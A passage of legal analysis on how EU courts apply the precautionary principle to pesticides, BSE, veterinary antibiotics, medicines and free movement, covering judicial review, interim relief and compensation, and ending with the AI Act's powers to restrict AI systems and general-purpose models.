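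Gowan sold fenarimol, a fungicide that scientists suspected of disrupting hormones. The pesticides law of the time allowed approvals of up to ten years, but the Commission approved fenarimol for eighteen months and only for certain crops. Gowan argued that the scientific evaluation had been favourable and did not justify such tight conditions. The Court of Justice upheld them because scientists had not yet settled how to test such substances for effects on the hormone system.

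A cap reduces the dose while the product stays on sale, which makes sense if the harm probably grows with exposure. A short approval also keeps the product available and gives the maker a reason to resolve the doubt, but this helps only if the maker has enough time. In Bayer, the company and the Commission agreed that filling the gaps in the bee data would take at least one or two years after the authorities published guidance on the tests. If no accepted test exists, an eighteen-month approval may do little more than delay the product's withdrawal.

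### Travel restrictions during the pandemic

In the COVID-19 cases, courts extended this reasoning from products to people. Daan Bodson discusses two of these cases in a 2025 post on the EU Law Analysis blog. In Nordic Info (C-128/22), decided on 5 December 2023, a travel agency specialising in Scandinavia challenged Belgium's ban on non-essential trips to countries it had classed as high-risk. In LDL (E-5/23), decided on 21 March 2024, the EFTA Court considered a Norwegian rule that made people arriving from abroad quarantine in designated hotels.

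EU citizens have a right to move freely between member states, and a parallel right exists in the European Economic Area. Governments may restrict it to protect public health if the restriction is proportionate. The EU Court of Justice and the EFTA Court have both applied the precautionary principle when assessing proportionality. In Bodson's account, a measure is suitable if it appears reasonably capable of achieving its aim, given what scientists know at the time. It is necessary unless another measure would clearly be just as effective and less restrictive. In the final balancing, uncertainty about the disease counts in favour of protecting health.

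He calls this the first use of the precautionary principle in free-movement case law. That is true of the movement of persons, but the corn flakes and vitamins cases had already applied the principle to the movement of goods, and the beef judgments had been similarly lenient about alternatives. Both courts were answering questions from national judges, who still had to apply the test to the facts, so neither court finally decided that the restrictions were lawful.

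Neither court limited its reasoning to emergencies, and Bodson argues that governments could apply the same reasoning to the mental-health risks of social media, for example by banning endless scrolling for under-16s. He accepts that they could do so only where EU legislation, such as the Digital Services Act, has not already settled the matter. The rulings support his argument to the extent that depression and anxiety are health risks. They offer less support for action against other kinds of harm, and a government would still need evidence that the feature it wants to ban contributes to these conditions.

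### Who fills the gaps, and how long a measure may last

A precautionary measure is provisional because it rests on a gap in knowledge that research may close. As with the beef ban, it does not need an end date. The European Commission's view is that a measure may continue as long as the evidence is incomplete or inconclusive and the risk still seems too high for society to bear.

This could leave a company waiting indefinitely unless somebody is required to do the research. The law under which the authority acts usually determines who must do it. The MMT directive required the Commission to develop a test method and report by the end of 2012. Depending on the results, the cap could then be lowered, even to zero, or raised if a risk assessment justified that. Pesticide producers have to demonstrate safety themselves, and the Bayer litigation shows how far that burden extends once a product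 is on the market.

Bayer argued that the Commission should have let it produce the missing data before restricting its products. It had submitted a further 1,000-page study in January 2013, after EFSA had finished its report. The General Court held that the Commission was allowed to have its own staff read the study instead of sending it to EFSA, and that the public interest in acting promptly outweighed the companies' interest in gaining time. The producers had a right to comment on EFSA's findings and on the draft restrictions, and did so, but they had no right to postpone the decision.

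The Court of Justice agreed that an authority need not wait for ongoing studies merely because they might cast doubt on the existing data. It applied the standard of evidence from Artegodan and added that, once the Commission has met that standard, the producer must show that its substance satisfies the approval criteria. The Court also refused to require stronger evidence against substances the EU had already approved than against new ones.

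In exchange, the Commission had promised to start reviewing new scientific information within two years. Such a review can loosen or tighten restrictions. In May 2018, a few days after the General Court's judgment, the Commission adopted stricter conditions for the neonicotinoids. Further studies may therefore strengthen the case against a product, even when its producer expects them to clear it.

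The Court of Justice also corrected the lower court by holding that the Commission may re-examine a pesticide's approval at any time, even if nothing new has emerged. But the Commission needs new scientific or technical knowledge to withdraw or change the approval, which may come from applying better methods to an old question.

### France's fight against looser rules for sheep and goats

Unlike most companies and governments in these cases, France went to court in *France v Commission* to keep a restriction, not to have one lifted. The dispute was about transmissible spongiform encephalopathies (TSEs), the family of brain diseases that includes BSE and scrapie. Nobody had shown that scrapie could infect people, but scientists feared that BSE might be present in flocks that seemed to have only scrapie.

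From 2003, if one animal in a flock had a TSE, the whole flock except genetically resistant animals had to be slaughtered. In 2005 the Commission introduced a laboratory test to tell BSE from scrapie. It reasoned that if the test ruled out BSE, there was no longer a risk to public health, and killing the whole flock might be disproportionate.

France's food safety agency, AFSSA, disagreed. It advised that the test could not rule out BSE in the animal tested, let alone in the rest of the flock, and that other TSE strains might also infect people. The Commission then consulted EFSA, which reported in March 2007 that there was no evidence of a link between scrapie and human disease. The BSE agent was the only TSE agent known to pass to people, but EFSA could not rule out that others might.

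In June 2007 the Commission relaxed the rules. If the test had excluded BSE, a government could let farmers keep the flock in some circumstances, or have it slaughtered for food instead of destroyed. Animals over eighteen months old had to pass a rapid TSE test before anyone could eat them. France sued (T-257/07) and asked the judge to suspend the new rules until the case was decided.

He did so on 28 September 2007. In the Court of First Instance's *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (2007), he found real scientific uncertainty about whether TSEs other than BSE could infect people and about how reliable the test was. France's arguments were therefore serious enough to need a full examination. The matter was urgent because infected meat might reach consumers before the final judgment. Weighing the interests, he gave health precedence over economic considerations.

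The Commission asked EFSA to clarify its opinion and in June 2008 adopted a new regulation, with fuller reasons, that again relaxed the rules. France obtained another suspension that October, so the stricter regime remained in place while the case continued.

In September 2011 the General Court dismissed France's action, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice dismissed France's appeal (C-601/11 P). The judges accepted that the Commission could relax the rules based on the new tests and EFSA's advice, even if this might slightly increase people's exposure to TSEs. The Commission had judged the remaining risk acceptable, and France had not shown that this was a manifest error.

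France had persuaded the interim judge with much the same evidence, but he only had to decide whether its case was serious. To win the action, France had to show that the Commission was plainly wrong. It could not do that by showing that scientists were unable to exclude a risk. The rule in Pfizer against demanding proof of zero risk also covers decisions to relax a precaution, as the General Court later confirmed in Bayer. Otherwise precautionary measures would be almost impossible to remove.

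Under the interim order, the institutions should also propose changing a measure if new information alters how serious the risk appears or shows that a milder measure can contain it. The flock rules arguably met both conditions, since scientists had looked for a link between scrapie and human disease without finding one, and the laboratory test offered a less drastic way of detecting BSE. A company that wants a restriction lifted therefore has a better argument if it can offer a reliable way of controlling the danger than if it only points out that nobody has been hurt so far. Even then, the Commission has discretion over how much risk to accept, which helped it loosen the rules for sheep but would equally have helped it keep them.

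### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is self-defeating because precautions create risks too. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal, and a regulator that delays a medicine for further tests may leave patients untreated. A principle that forbids every step that might cause serious harm also forbids such precautions. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they concentrate on risks that are vivid or new to them and neglect the rest.

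Sunstein objected much less to weaker versions of the principle, which say only that a lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction. EU law is closer to these versions, since it rejects both conjecture as grounds for action and zero risk as a goal. The Commission's guidelines also require a measure to reduce risk overall. On paper, this answers Sunstein's objection, because a comparison of action and inaction should include the dangers of whatever replaces the banned product.

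In the Bayer case, the manufacturers argued that farmers without neonicotinoids would return to older, less targeted insecticides and spray them in higher doses. Nobody had assessed those products under the new criteria for bees, so the restrictions might harm the bees they were meant to protect.

The General Court agreed that the Commission had to expect some farmers to switch, but rejected the argument, mainly for lack of evidence. The Humboldt study dealt with economic losses and did not cover bees. The only environmental effect it examined was on the EU's carbon balance, through the extra farmland that imports would require elsewhere. The judges added that emergency authorisations would limit the use of replacement products, and that the four countries with earlier suspensions had not reported any environmental damage.

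This is a reasonable way to treat a claim that the companies had not supported, even though they had paid for a study and were well placed to investigate. But the judges treated the two risks differently. The Commission could restrict spraying that EFSA had never assessed, because it could reasonably assume that the danger was similar. The companies, however, had to demonstrate the danger from the replacements, and the Commission did not have to investigate it. Sunstein complains that regulators do this, giving uncertainty about the product more weight than uncertainty about its substitute.

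A later ruling also undermines the judges' reliance on emergency authorisations. In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Pesticide Action Network Europe (C-162/21), that governments could not use them to allow seeds treated with a product that the EU had expressly banned for that purpose. Governments can therefore no longer use this exception to ease a ban on treated seeds, which were central to the 2013 restrictions.

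The rule that health and the environment take precedence over economic interests does not help when both options endanger bees, or when both endanger patients. The authority then has to compare the risks, and the judges will intervene only if its choice is manifestly inappropriate. The cost duty therefore ensures that the authority considers the substitute, but does not guarantee that anyone studies it. A company worried about what will replace its product should submit evidence on the substitute before the authority decides, because the authority will then find it harder to justify leaving it out of the comparison.

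## In court: how closely judges look, whether the order is suspended, and who pays

When a precautionary measure takes a company's product off the market, the company can ask the courts to annul the measure, suspend it until they rule, and make the authority pay for the losses. Judges seldom grant any of these requests. They leave scientific and political judgments largely to the authority, which also makes suspension and compensation harder to win. They show much the same restraint when people complain that an authority has done too little.

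### What judges leave to the authority

In *Commission of the European Communities v Cambridge Healthcare Supplies Ltd* (2001), a dispute over the slimming drugs that the Commission tried to withdraw in 2000, the President of the Court of Justice described such a withdrawal as the result of complex medical assessments, for which the authority has wide discretion. Judges check that the authority has the facts and the law right. Beyond that, they ask only whether it made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion, and they may not replace its assessment with their own.

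A manifest error of assessment is an obvious mistake in judging complex facts, so an expert who disagrees is rarely enough to prove one. France, for example, needed evidence that made the Commission's view of the risk from sheep and goats implausible. If a committee relies on five studies and the company's toxicologist prefers a sixth, the committee's conclusion is still plausible. It would not be plausible if the committee had misread a dose by a factor of a thousand, or if all five studies concerned a different substance.

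Companies do sometimes prove such errors. In November 2022 the General Court annulled the EU's classification of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled as a powder. The judges found that the EU's experts, who had relied on a study of rats, had not considered everything relevant to whether the particles had overloaded the animals' lungs. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025.

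In Fedesa (1990), a challenge to the EU's ban on growth hormones for livestock, the Court of Justice held that the authority's discretion covers, to some extent, the finding of the basic facts behind a measure. In Tetra Laval (2005), a case on company mergers, the Court required closer review. Judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and that it can support the authority's conclusions. The General Court has used the same formula in pesticide cases. Much therefore depends on how strictly the judges in a given case apply the requirement that the evidence can support the conclusions.

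### What they check in full

Judges are stricter about procedure, which they can examine without deciding which scientists are right. In the leading case, from 1991, the Technical University of Munich had bought an electron microscope from Japan and wanted to import it free of customs duty. The Commission refused because it believed, on the advice of a group of experts, that a European company made an equivalent instrument.

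The Court of Justice declared the refusal invalid. Nothing showed that the experts knew enough about the research to judge what equipment it needed, the university had had no chance to explain itself to them, and the Commission's reasons were inadequate. The case established the rule that an authority with wide discretion must examine all the relevant aspects carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give proper reasons. Pfizer and Alpharma relied on the same duties when they challenged the Council's use of scientific advice.

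A procedural complaint has to matter to the result. Cambridge Healthcare Supplies, a small British firm that sold the slimming drug phentermine, objected that the medicines committee had missed its deadlines and had given its first opinion without warning the firm that it might recommend withdrawal for lack of efficacy. The Court of Justice's President did not accept these objections. The firm had supplied data on efficacy and spoken to the committee before that opinion, had commented again before the final one, and could not say what harm the delays had done. The Commission also did not have to give its own reasons, because it had followed the committee's advice.

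The right to be heard is strongest for someone named in a decision. Makers of a product covered by a general regulation usually have only the rights to comment that the relevant legislation gives them.

National judges may be equally restrained when they review a national authority's order. In Upjohn (1999), about Britain's withdrawal of the sleeping pill triazolam, the Court of Justice held that EU law does not require member states to let their judges decide the scientific question for themselves. The judges must still be able to apply the relevant principles of EU law.

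### Asking for a suspension

Suing does not stop a measure from taking effect. The applicant must apply separately for interim relief, and the judge then considers three things:

- whether the applicant has an arguable case (lawyers call this a *prima facie* case)
- whether the matter is urgent, meaning that the applicant would suffer serious and irreparable damage before the final judgment
- whether the interest in suspending the measure outweighs the interest in keeping it

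The judge may consider these conditions in any order, and an applicant who fails any one of them loses. The first is usually the easiest to meet, because arguments that are not entirely unfounded are generally enough. Applicants still rarely succeed. According to the Court of Justice (2008), the Court of First Instance dealt with 37 applications for interim relief in 1999, in all fields of law, and suspended the contested measure in three.

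### The order of July 1996 on the beef ban

The British government applied for interim relief on 24 May 1996, the day it sued over the beef ban. It asked the judges to suspend the ban on everything except meat and bone meal and beef from cattle over 30 months old that did not meet a new quality scheme. Failing that, it asked them to suspend the ban only for particular goods, such as cattle born after 1 May 1996 or exports to non-EU countries. Thirteen judges of the Court of Justice ruled seven weeks later in *Order of the Court* (1996).

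The judges thought most of the British arguments weak at first sight. More than 23,000 cattle born after the 1988 feed ban had developed BSE, and in September 1995 inspectors had found that 48% of slaughterhouses did not fully comply with the rules. But the judges accepted that one point needed a full hearing. The directives dealt with trade inside the Community, so it was unclear whether the Commission could use them to stop exports to the rest of the world.

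To show urgency, the government said that its beef and cattle exports were worth over ECU 840 million in 1995 and that the sector helped to keep some 500,000 people in work. It estimated that losses could exceed ECU 1.2 billion a year and that the crisis immediately threatened about 55,000 jobs. A member state may rely on damage to a whole sector of its economy, while a company may rely only on damage to itself. The judges accepted that the damage was severe and that some of it might be irreparable.

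The judges were not persuaded that the ban had caused the loss. Demand for beef had collapsed a week earlier, when SEAC and the British government announced the likely link with CJD, and other countries had closed their markets before the Commission acted. The EU was also paying towards the cost of the crisis. This reasoning disadvantages applicants whose products have already frightened the public, because the more alarming the news behind a measure, the less of the loss they can blame on the measure.

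The Court of Justice added that Britain would have lost even if it had fully proved irreparable harm. In balancing the interests, judges weigh the money and customers an applicant may lose if a measure stays in force and is later annulled against the harm people may suffer, which no judgment can reverse, if it is suspended and later upheld. The judges wrote that "there can be no hesitation" in this case, because CJD was fatal and had no cure, and exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation for the new cases.

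### The antibiotics orders of June 1999

Three years later the President of the Court of First Instance, sitting alone, considered the ban on virginiamycin and bacitracin zinc. Pfizer and Alpharma disagreed fundamentally with the Council about when an authority may withdraw an antibiotic as a precaution, and he left that question for the main action.

The companies failed to show urgency. Judges do not normally regard a purely financial loss as irreparable, because money can make up for it later, according to the official summary of the Court of First Instance's Alpharma order. Pfizer and Alpharma therefore had to show that the ban would endanger their existence or permanently damage their market shares. They pointed to Pfizer's factory at Rixensart in Belgium and Alpharma's plant in Oslo. According to the Court's press release, the President found no proof that either would close, since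 both companies could still sell outside the Community. He also considered how much of their turnover depended on the two products, and noted that the ban was not final.

The interim judge would have refused to suspend the ban in any event, because health took precedence over the companies' losses. He found it "not impossible" that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people, in which case doctors might lose important medicines. The same court set a higher standard in its final judgments, which required the risk to be adequately supported by scientific data. An interim judge has no time to test the data, so a possibility too weak to justify a ban at trial may be enough to keep the ban in force until then.

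Pfizer appealed, together with some of the parties that had joined the case on its side. In *Pfizer Animal Health SA and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (1999), the President of the Court of Justice held that only damage to the party seeking the suspension counts towards urgency. Supporters may describe their own losses, but they have no separate claim to interim protection. The judge can consider losses to farmers or customers only when balancing the interests, where they are weighed against public health.

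### Years off the market before judgment

The antibiotics ban took full effect on 1 July 1999, the day after the orders refusing to suspend it. The final judgments came more than three years later, on 11 September 2002. Both companies lost, so the refusal deprived them of nothing they were entitled to.

In 2000 the President of the Court of First Instance suspended the withdrawals in response to nine applications. He could not see why the Commission had reached opposite conclusions from the same data in 1996 and 2000, and he considered the risks slight. He also thought that once doctors had switched to other drugs, a manufacturer would probably never win them back. The Commission appealed against eight of the nine orders, but not the first, which was in favour of Artegodan.

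In April 2001 the President of the Court of Justice set aside the order protecting Cambridge Healthcare Supplies. The lower judge had ignored the main reason for withdrawing the drugs, which was that the experts no longer believed they worked. Even a small risk may be too much for a drug with no benefit. The President then decided the application himself and refused it.

His order shows what a company has to prove. The firm said it might not survive without phentermine, which brought in 35% to 40% of its turnover, but the only accounts it produced were drafts ending in March 1999, and they did not support the claim. It also failed to identify any legal or structural obstacle that would stop doctors from prescribing the drug again if the firm won its case. And it had started trading in January 1998, after Belgium had asked the medicines committee to look at phentermine. The President held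 that companies in a heavily regulated market must protect themselves against sudden withdrawals if they do not want to bear the loss.

The President saw no manifest error at first sight, and the firm had not persuaded him that the Commission lacked the power to act. Nineteen months later, the Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawals because the Commission had no such power and, in any case, no new data. An early impression can therefore be badly wrong, and the company bears the resulting loss. Cambridge Healthcare Supplies would probably have lost its suspension even if the President had predicted the result, since he also held that health would outweigh the firm's interests.

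A company can ask the General Court to speed up the main case, although a dispute over hundreds of pages of toxicology is poorly suited to this. In a national court, if the company's real target is an EU act behind the national order, the judge may suspend the order only under the conditions that the Court of Justice set in Zuckerfabrik (1991). The judge must seriously doubt that the EU act is valid, refer that question to the Court of Justice unless it is already before that court, find the matter urgent and take the EU's interests into account.

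When health is on the applicant's side, the balance favours suspension, as France showed by twice blocking looser rules for sheep and goats.

### Who pays when the fear was unfounded or the ban unlawful

Judges deciding on interim relief treat lost profits as reparable because they assume the company can claim them later. The rules on compensation make that doubtful.

If a precautionary measure was lawful, the company normally gets no compensation, even if scientists later show that the product was harmless. In FIAMM (2008), the Court of Justice held that EU law, as it stood, did not make the EU liable for losses caused by lawful legislation. A long period of undisturbed sales does not create a right to continue selling either. Pfizer argued that the ban on virginiamycin breached its legitimate expectations, but the Court of First Instance rejected this and all of Pfizer's other claims, according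 to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law.

An unlawful measure gives a right to compensation only if the authority broke a rule intended to give rights to individuals, the breach was sufficiently serious, and it directly caused the loss. The Court of Justice applies the same conditions to the EU institutions and to member states that break EU law.

Most claims fail on the second condition. In *Commission of the European Communities v CEVA Santé Animale SA* (2005), the Court of Justice asked whether the institution had "manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its discretion". Where an authority has little or no discretion, any infringement may be enough. The precautionary principle gives authorities wide discretion by design, so a company can prove that a measure was unlawful and still fail to get compensation.

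That case was about delay. CEVA and Pfizer sold veterinary medicines containing progesterone, a natural hormone, and in 1993 CEVA asked the Commission to decide how much progesterone could remain in food from treated cattle and horses. The EU's veterinary medicines committee advised in 1996 that no limit was necessary. The Commission asked the committee to reconsider because of new data on a related hormone. In April 1999 another EU committee concluded that no safe threshold could be set, while an international expert body saw no need for numerical limits. The veterinary committee repeated its original advice that December.

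Under the legislation, farmers could not give animals any substance that was not on the approved lists by 1 January 2000. The Commission made no proposal until July 2001, so the companies' products were banned without a decision on them. The Court of First Instance held the Commission liable in 2003 for neglecting the companies' interests after the committee's second favourable opinion.

The Court of Justice reversed that ruling in 2005. The lower court had not explained why the Commission should follow one committee and disregard the others, or established how much discretion the Commission had. In delicate and controversial cases, the Commission needs enough time to have the science re-examined. The Commission did not act unreasonably by waiting until May 2000 for the second committee to review its opinion and then considering whether these uses of progesterone should continue at all. Progesterone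 went onto the list, for limited uses, in October 2003, ten years after CEVA had applied, and the companies received no compensation for the delay.

The Court took the point about time from Bergaderm (2000). A French company had sold a sun oil containing bergamot essence, and the Commission restricted a group of substances in the oil because it suspected them of causing cancer. The company went into liquidation and claimed damages, but the Court of Justice found no sufficiently serious breach.

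Artegodan had a stronger case than either, because it had already won the annulment when it sued for the profits it lost while its drug was off the market. The General Court rejected the claim in 2010. It held that the rules dividing powers between the Commission and the member states do not exist to protect companies, so breaking them gave Artegodan no right to damages. The Commission had also misapplied the conditions for withdrawing a medicine, but this mistake was less serious because the conditions were complex and no earlier judgment had explained them. The Court of Justice dismissed the company's appeal in April 2012 (C-221/10 P).

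A manufacturer whose product is banned unlawfully may therefore be refused a suspension because money can repair the loss, then win the case and receive no compensation. Protecting the authority from liability has a purpose, since it might hesitate in an emergency if every mistake could cost it millions. But the losses then fall on companies that were right to challenge the ban. Legislators can spread those losses, as they did for beef farmers in 1996, and the courts have left that choice to them.

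### Can a court make an authority act?

The EU courts have sometimes described precaution as a duty. *Fact or fiction* quotes the Pfizer judgment, in which the Court of First Instance held that an authority "can be required to act" before any harm appears. It also quotes the French sheep litigation, in which the same court said an institution must act once a risk exceeds the level acceptable to society. Since the authority largely decides what level is acceptable, it can usually avoid the duty by accepting the risk.

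The most direct remedy is an action for failure to act, which works when legislation fixes what the authority must do and by when. EU law required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline because it wanted to assess the economic impact first. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the General Court declared the delay unlawful. CEVA and Pfizer had no such deadline, because the date in their case determined when unlisted substances became illegal, not when the Commission had to decide. Their action for failure to act also lost its purpose once the Commission submitted a proposal.

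Once an authority has acted, an opponent can challenge its decision as too lenient. Sweden did this successfully in Sweden v Commission (T-229/04), after the Commission had approved the weedkiller paraquat in 2003. The pesticides directive barred approval if workers would absorb more than a fixed acceptable level. Field studies from Guatemala and France had found exposure above that level. The Commission replied that paraquat was safe for people who used it as recommended.

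In July 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the approval of paraquat. It held that solid evidence that reasonably raises doubts about a substance's safety justifies refusing approval, even if the science remains uncertain. The Commission also lacked sufficient evidence that its proposed safeguards would protect hares and birds, and its reports did not assess published research on a possible link with Parkinson's disease. The judges did not have to decide whether paraquat was too dangerous, because the legislature had already fixed the exposure limit.

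In Blaise (C-616/17), the criminal court in Foix questioned the EU's pesticides regulation itself. The defendants had damaged containers of glyphosate-based weedkiller in French shops. The court was concerned that a manufacturer could choose which ingredient counted as the active one, that nobody properly tested mixtures, that companies supplied their own safety studies, and that finished products did not undergo long-term toxicity tests.

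The Court of Justice found nothing wrong with the regulation in October 2019. Any ingredient that acts on pests or plants counts as active, whatever the company calls it. Authorities must consider mixtures at both EU and national level. Companies must follow quality rules for their studies and submit independent published research, and authorities can demand more. National authorities may not approve a product unless they have ruled out long-term harm.

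*Fact or fiction* criticises this answer. The Court had said that the legislature must ensure that authorities receive enough information to assess the risks properly, but it then examined only whether the rules looked adequate in general, not how they worked in practice. A European Parliament committee had concluded that both the regulation and its implementation needed to improve. The Court had a reason to consider the rules separately from their enforcement, since bad enforcement does not make a law invalid. Under its reading of the law, opponents can also ask a national court to annul a particular authorisation if the authority never checked the finished product for long-term toxicity.

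PAN Europe (C-162/21), the ruling that emergency permits cannot override an express EU ban on treated seeds, began with such a national challenge. Two environmental groups and a beekeeper sued in Belgium's highest administrative court over neonicotinoid permits that Belgium had issued in 2018, and that court referred questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice drew on the aim of a high level of protection and on the precautionary principle, but did not need to decide how dangerous the seeds were.

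### Where judges stop

One academic account of these cases describes the judges' approach as quantitative, meaning that they will find a breach of the precautionary principle only when the uncertain risk and the gaps in the evidence are both very large, as with paraquat. In France's case about sheep and goats, the judges repeatedly described the risk as low or extremely low and upheld the looser rules. They will not decide whether a society should accept a given level of risk. After Blaise, they also will not treat poor implementation as a defect in the legislation.

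The account fits the results, but paraquat is a difficult example for it. The judges could compare the evidence with the exposure limit. Without that limit, they might have deferred to the Commission's view that careful users would be safe. The opponents who won these cases could point to an exposure limit, a deadline or an express prohibition, and someone who can point only to a worrying uncertainty has a much weaker case.

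The precautionary principle can still affect the outcome when legislation is open to more than one reading. In Confédération paysanne (2018), the Court of Justice had to decide whether the EU's directive on genetically modified organisms covered crops made with newer gene-editing techniques. The directive exempted mutagenesis, which alters an organism's own genes. Advocate General Bobek thought the exemption included new techniques. The Court limited it to methods with a long safety record, partly because a wider exemption would have conflicted with the precautionary principle. It also relied on a recital in the directive that supported the narrower reading.

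### Does deference let weak science through?

Both manufacturers and environmental groups make this complaint. Manufacturers can cite the tallow ban, which the BSE judges upheld without identifying a specific gap in knowledge, or the rat experiment that the Council relied on before any expert body had properly evaluated it. Environmental groups answer that the same test protects an authority that approves a product on thin evidence. Some scholars would therefore use a different test for measures that protect too little, asking whether the authority met its obligation to be cautious rather than whether it made an obvious mistake.

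The usual defence of limited judicial review is that judges cannot settle scientific disputes. They can appoint their own expert but seldom do, and when the data are missing, another expert can only add another opinion. Judges who prefer one toxicologist to another also take over a decision that belongs to someone politically accountable. The first interim orders on the slimming drugs illustrate the danger, because the judge called the risks slight without considering the experts' view that the drugs did not work.

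Yet the final judgment in the same litigation shows that judges can look closely without doing science. The Court of First Instance found the flaw in the Commission's case by reading the medical guidelines the Commission had cited, which required no pharmacological training. Judges can likewise ask whether an authority overlooked a contrary study, whether its advisers knew the field, and whether an experiment on one substance is evidence about another.

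The argument for deference is therefore persuasive when an authority chooses between two reasonable interpretations of the evidence, but much less so when it describes what the evidence contains. The argument is weakest when an authority acts on very few documents, because close reading can then reveal few errors. In those cases the outcome depends mostly on which side has to supply the missing evidence.

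## The AI Act's powers to restrict or withdraw an AI system or model

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) determines what an authority must show before it can act against an AI system. It contains two sets of powers. The first set covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that remove unsafe products such as toys and toasters from sale, supervise most of these systems. The second set covers general-purpose AI models, the technology on which companies build such products. The Commission and its AI Office hold these powers.

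The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed many duties and gave the AI Office new powers over some systems, but it did not change the main articles on halting a system or a model.

### From suspicion to a ban on an AI system

Suppose a companion chatbot seems to deepen depression in some lonely users, but no study has settled whether it does. Article 79 of the AI Act requires a national authority to evaluate an AI system once it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

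This first threshold is low. The Act defines risk much as the General Food Law does. Under Article 79, which refers to a 2019 regulation on market surveillance (Regulation 2019/1020), a product "presents" a risk if it has "the potential to affect adversely" a protected interest to a degree that goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. A plausible danger supported by some evidence should be enough, and a few credible clinical reports about the chatbot would probably qualify.

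But the authority then evaluates the system's compliance with "all the requirements and obligations" in the Act, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79*. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. (Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already use.) If the company does not take adequate action in time, the authority must take "all appropriate provisional measures", which may include banning the system from the national market.

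The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, or 30 days where the system breaches one of the Act's prohibitions, the law treats the ban as justified. If somebody objects, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified, and its decision affects the whole EU.

A measure under the General Food Law is provisional because scientists have not finished their work, whereas a measure under Article 79 is provisional because other governments may still object to it. The authority adopts an Article 79 measure only after it has found a breach, so a plausible risk is enough for it to investigate the chatbot but not to shut it down.

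Authorities also have few rules to enforce for now, because the Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Those for systems used in areas such as recruitment or education will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until then, an authority can rely mainly on the Act's transparency duties and its list of prohibited practices. One prohibition covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or hardship, but only if they distort behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to do so. Unsettled research on depression might not be enough to show that such harm is reasonably likely.

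To enforce some prohibitions, the authority does not have to prove harm or rely on the precautionary principle, because the legislature has already judged the danger. Since 2 December 2026, for example, companies may not market systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, and breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

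### Systems that follow the rules and are still dangerous

Article 82 covers a system that complies with the Act but "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority must first evaluate the system under Article 79 and consult the national body that protects fundamental rights. The authority then requires the company to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk.

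This is the closest the rules on AI systems come to a precautionary power, because the authority does not have to find a breach. It must find a risk, and having reason to consider that one exists is not enough, but a risk is by definition a probability of harm, not harm that has already happened. The article does not mention withdrawal, although that may be the only appropriate measure if the company cannot fix the system.

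Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, however, and the companion chatbot is probably not one of them. The article has formally applied since August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so Article 82 can apply to few systems before December 2027.

The 2019 regulation may fill part of this gap. It also applies to AI systems, and it requires authorities to act against a product that is "liable to compromise the health or safety of users", even if the product breaks no specific rule. An authority could use this against the chatbot. The company would argue that the AI Act deals specifically with compliant systems and allows action only against high-risk ones, so an authority may not bypass Article 82 by relying on a more general text. Fidenato gives this argument some support, because the Court of Justice refused to let a general principle replace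 the conditions of a specific emergency clause. No EU court has decided the question for AI.

### The AI Office's new role as a market surveillance authority

The AI Office now replaces the national authorities when a company builds a system on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The same applies when the system and the model come from firms in one corporate group, and to AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Under Article 75, national authorities remain responsible for some systems based on a company's own model, including those for critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

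The AI Office may open an investigation when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance". It can inspect premises, demand access to the system and make a company's promises legally binding. Before deciding that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. It must also tell the national authority concerned before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system on that country's market. A company that disobeys faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

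These powers again depend mostly on a breach. The Omnibus lets the AI Office use the measures listed in the 2019 regulation, but it does not state whether the Office may use them against a system that complies. The legislators warned in a recital that the Office may not use a general power to avoid the limits on a related specific one.

### Alerts, information requests and evaluations of models

The Act's powers over models are strongest for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The definition of systemic risk covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if these effects can spread at scale. A harm that has not happened yet can therefore count.

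The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can start a case by issuing an alert. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90*, the panel must have "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Suspicion is enough, but it must concern a particular danger from a particular model rather than a general fear of advanced AI. An alert permits the Commission to use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", so it leads to an inquiry and not directly to an order.

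The Commission can also act without an alert. Under Article 91 it can demand documentation, and any other information it needs to check compliance, from a model's provider, the Act's term for the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if this information is insufficient, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92. The Office can also use Article 92 to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert, and the Article sets no threshold of suspicion for doing so. The Office can ask for access through the model's programming interface or for its source code, and may appoint outside experts.

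The public has less access to this procedure than companies do. The AI Office's complaints tool does not accept complaints about model providers' duties, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Businesses that build on someone else's model have a separate channel, and people who work with a provider can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool.

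### What "serious and substantiated concern" governs

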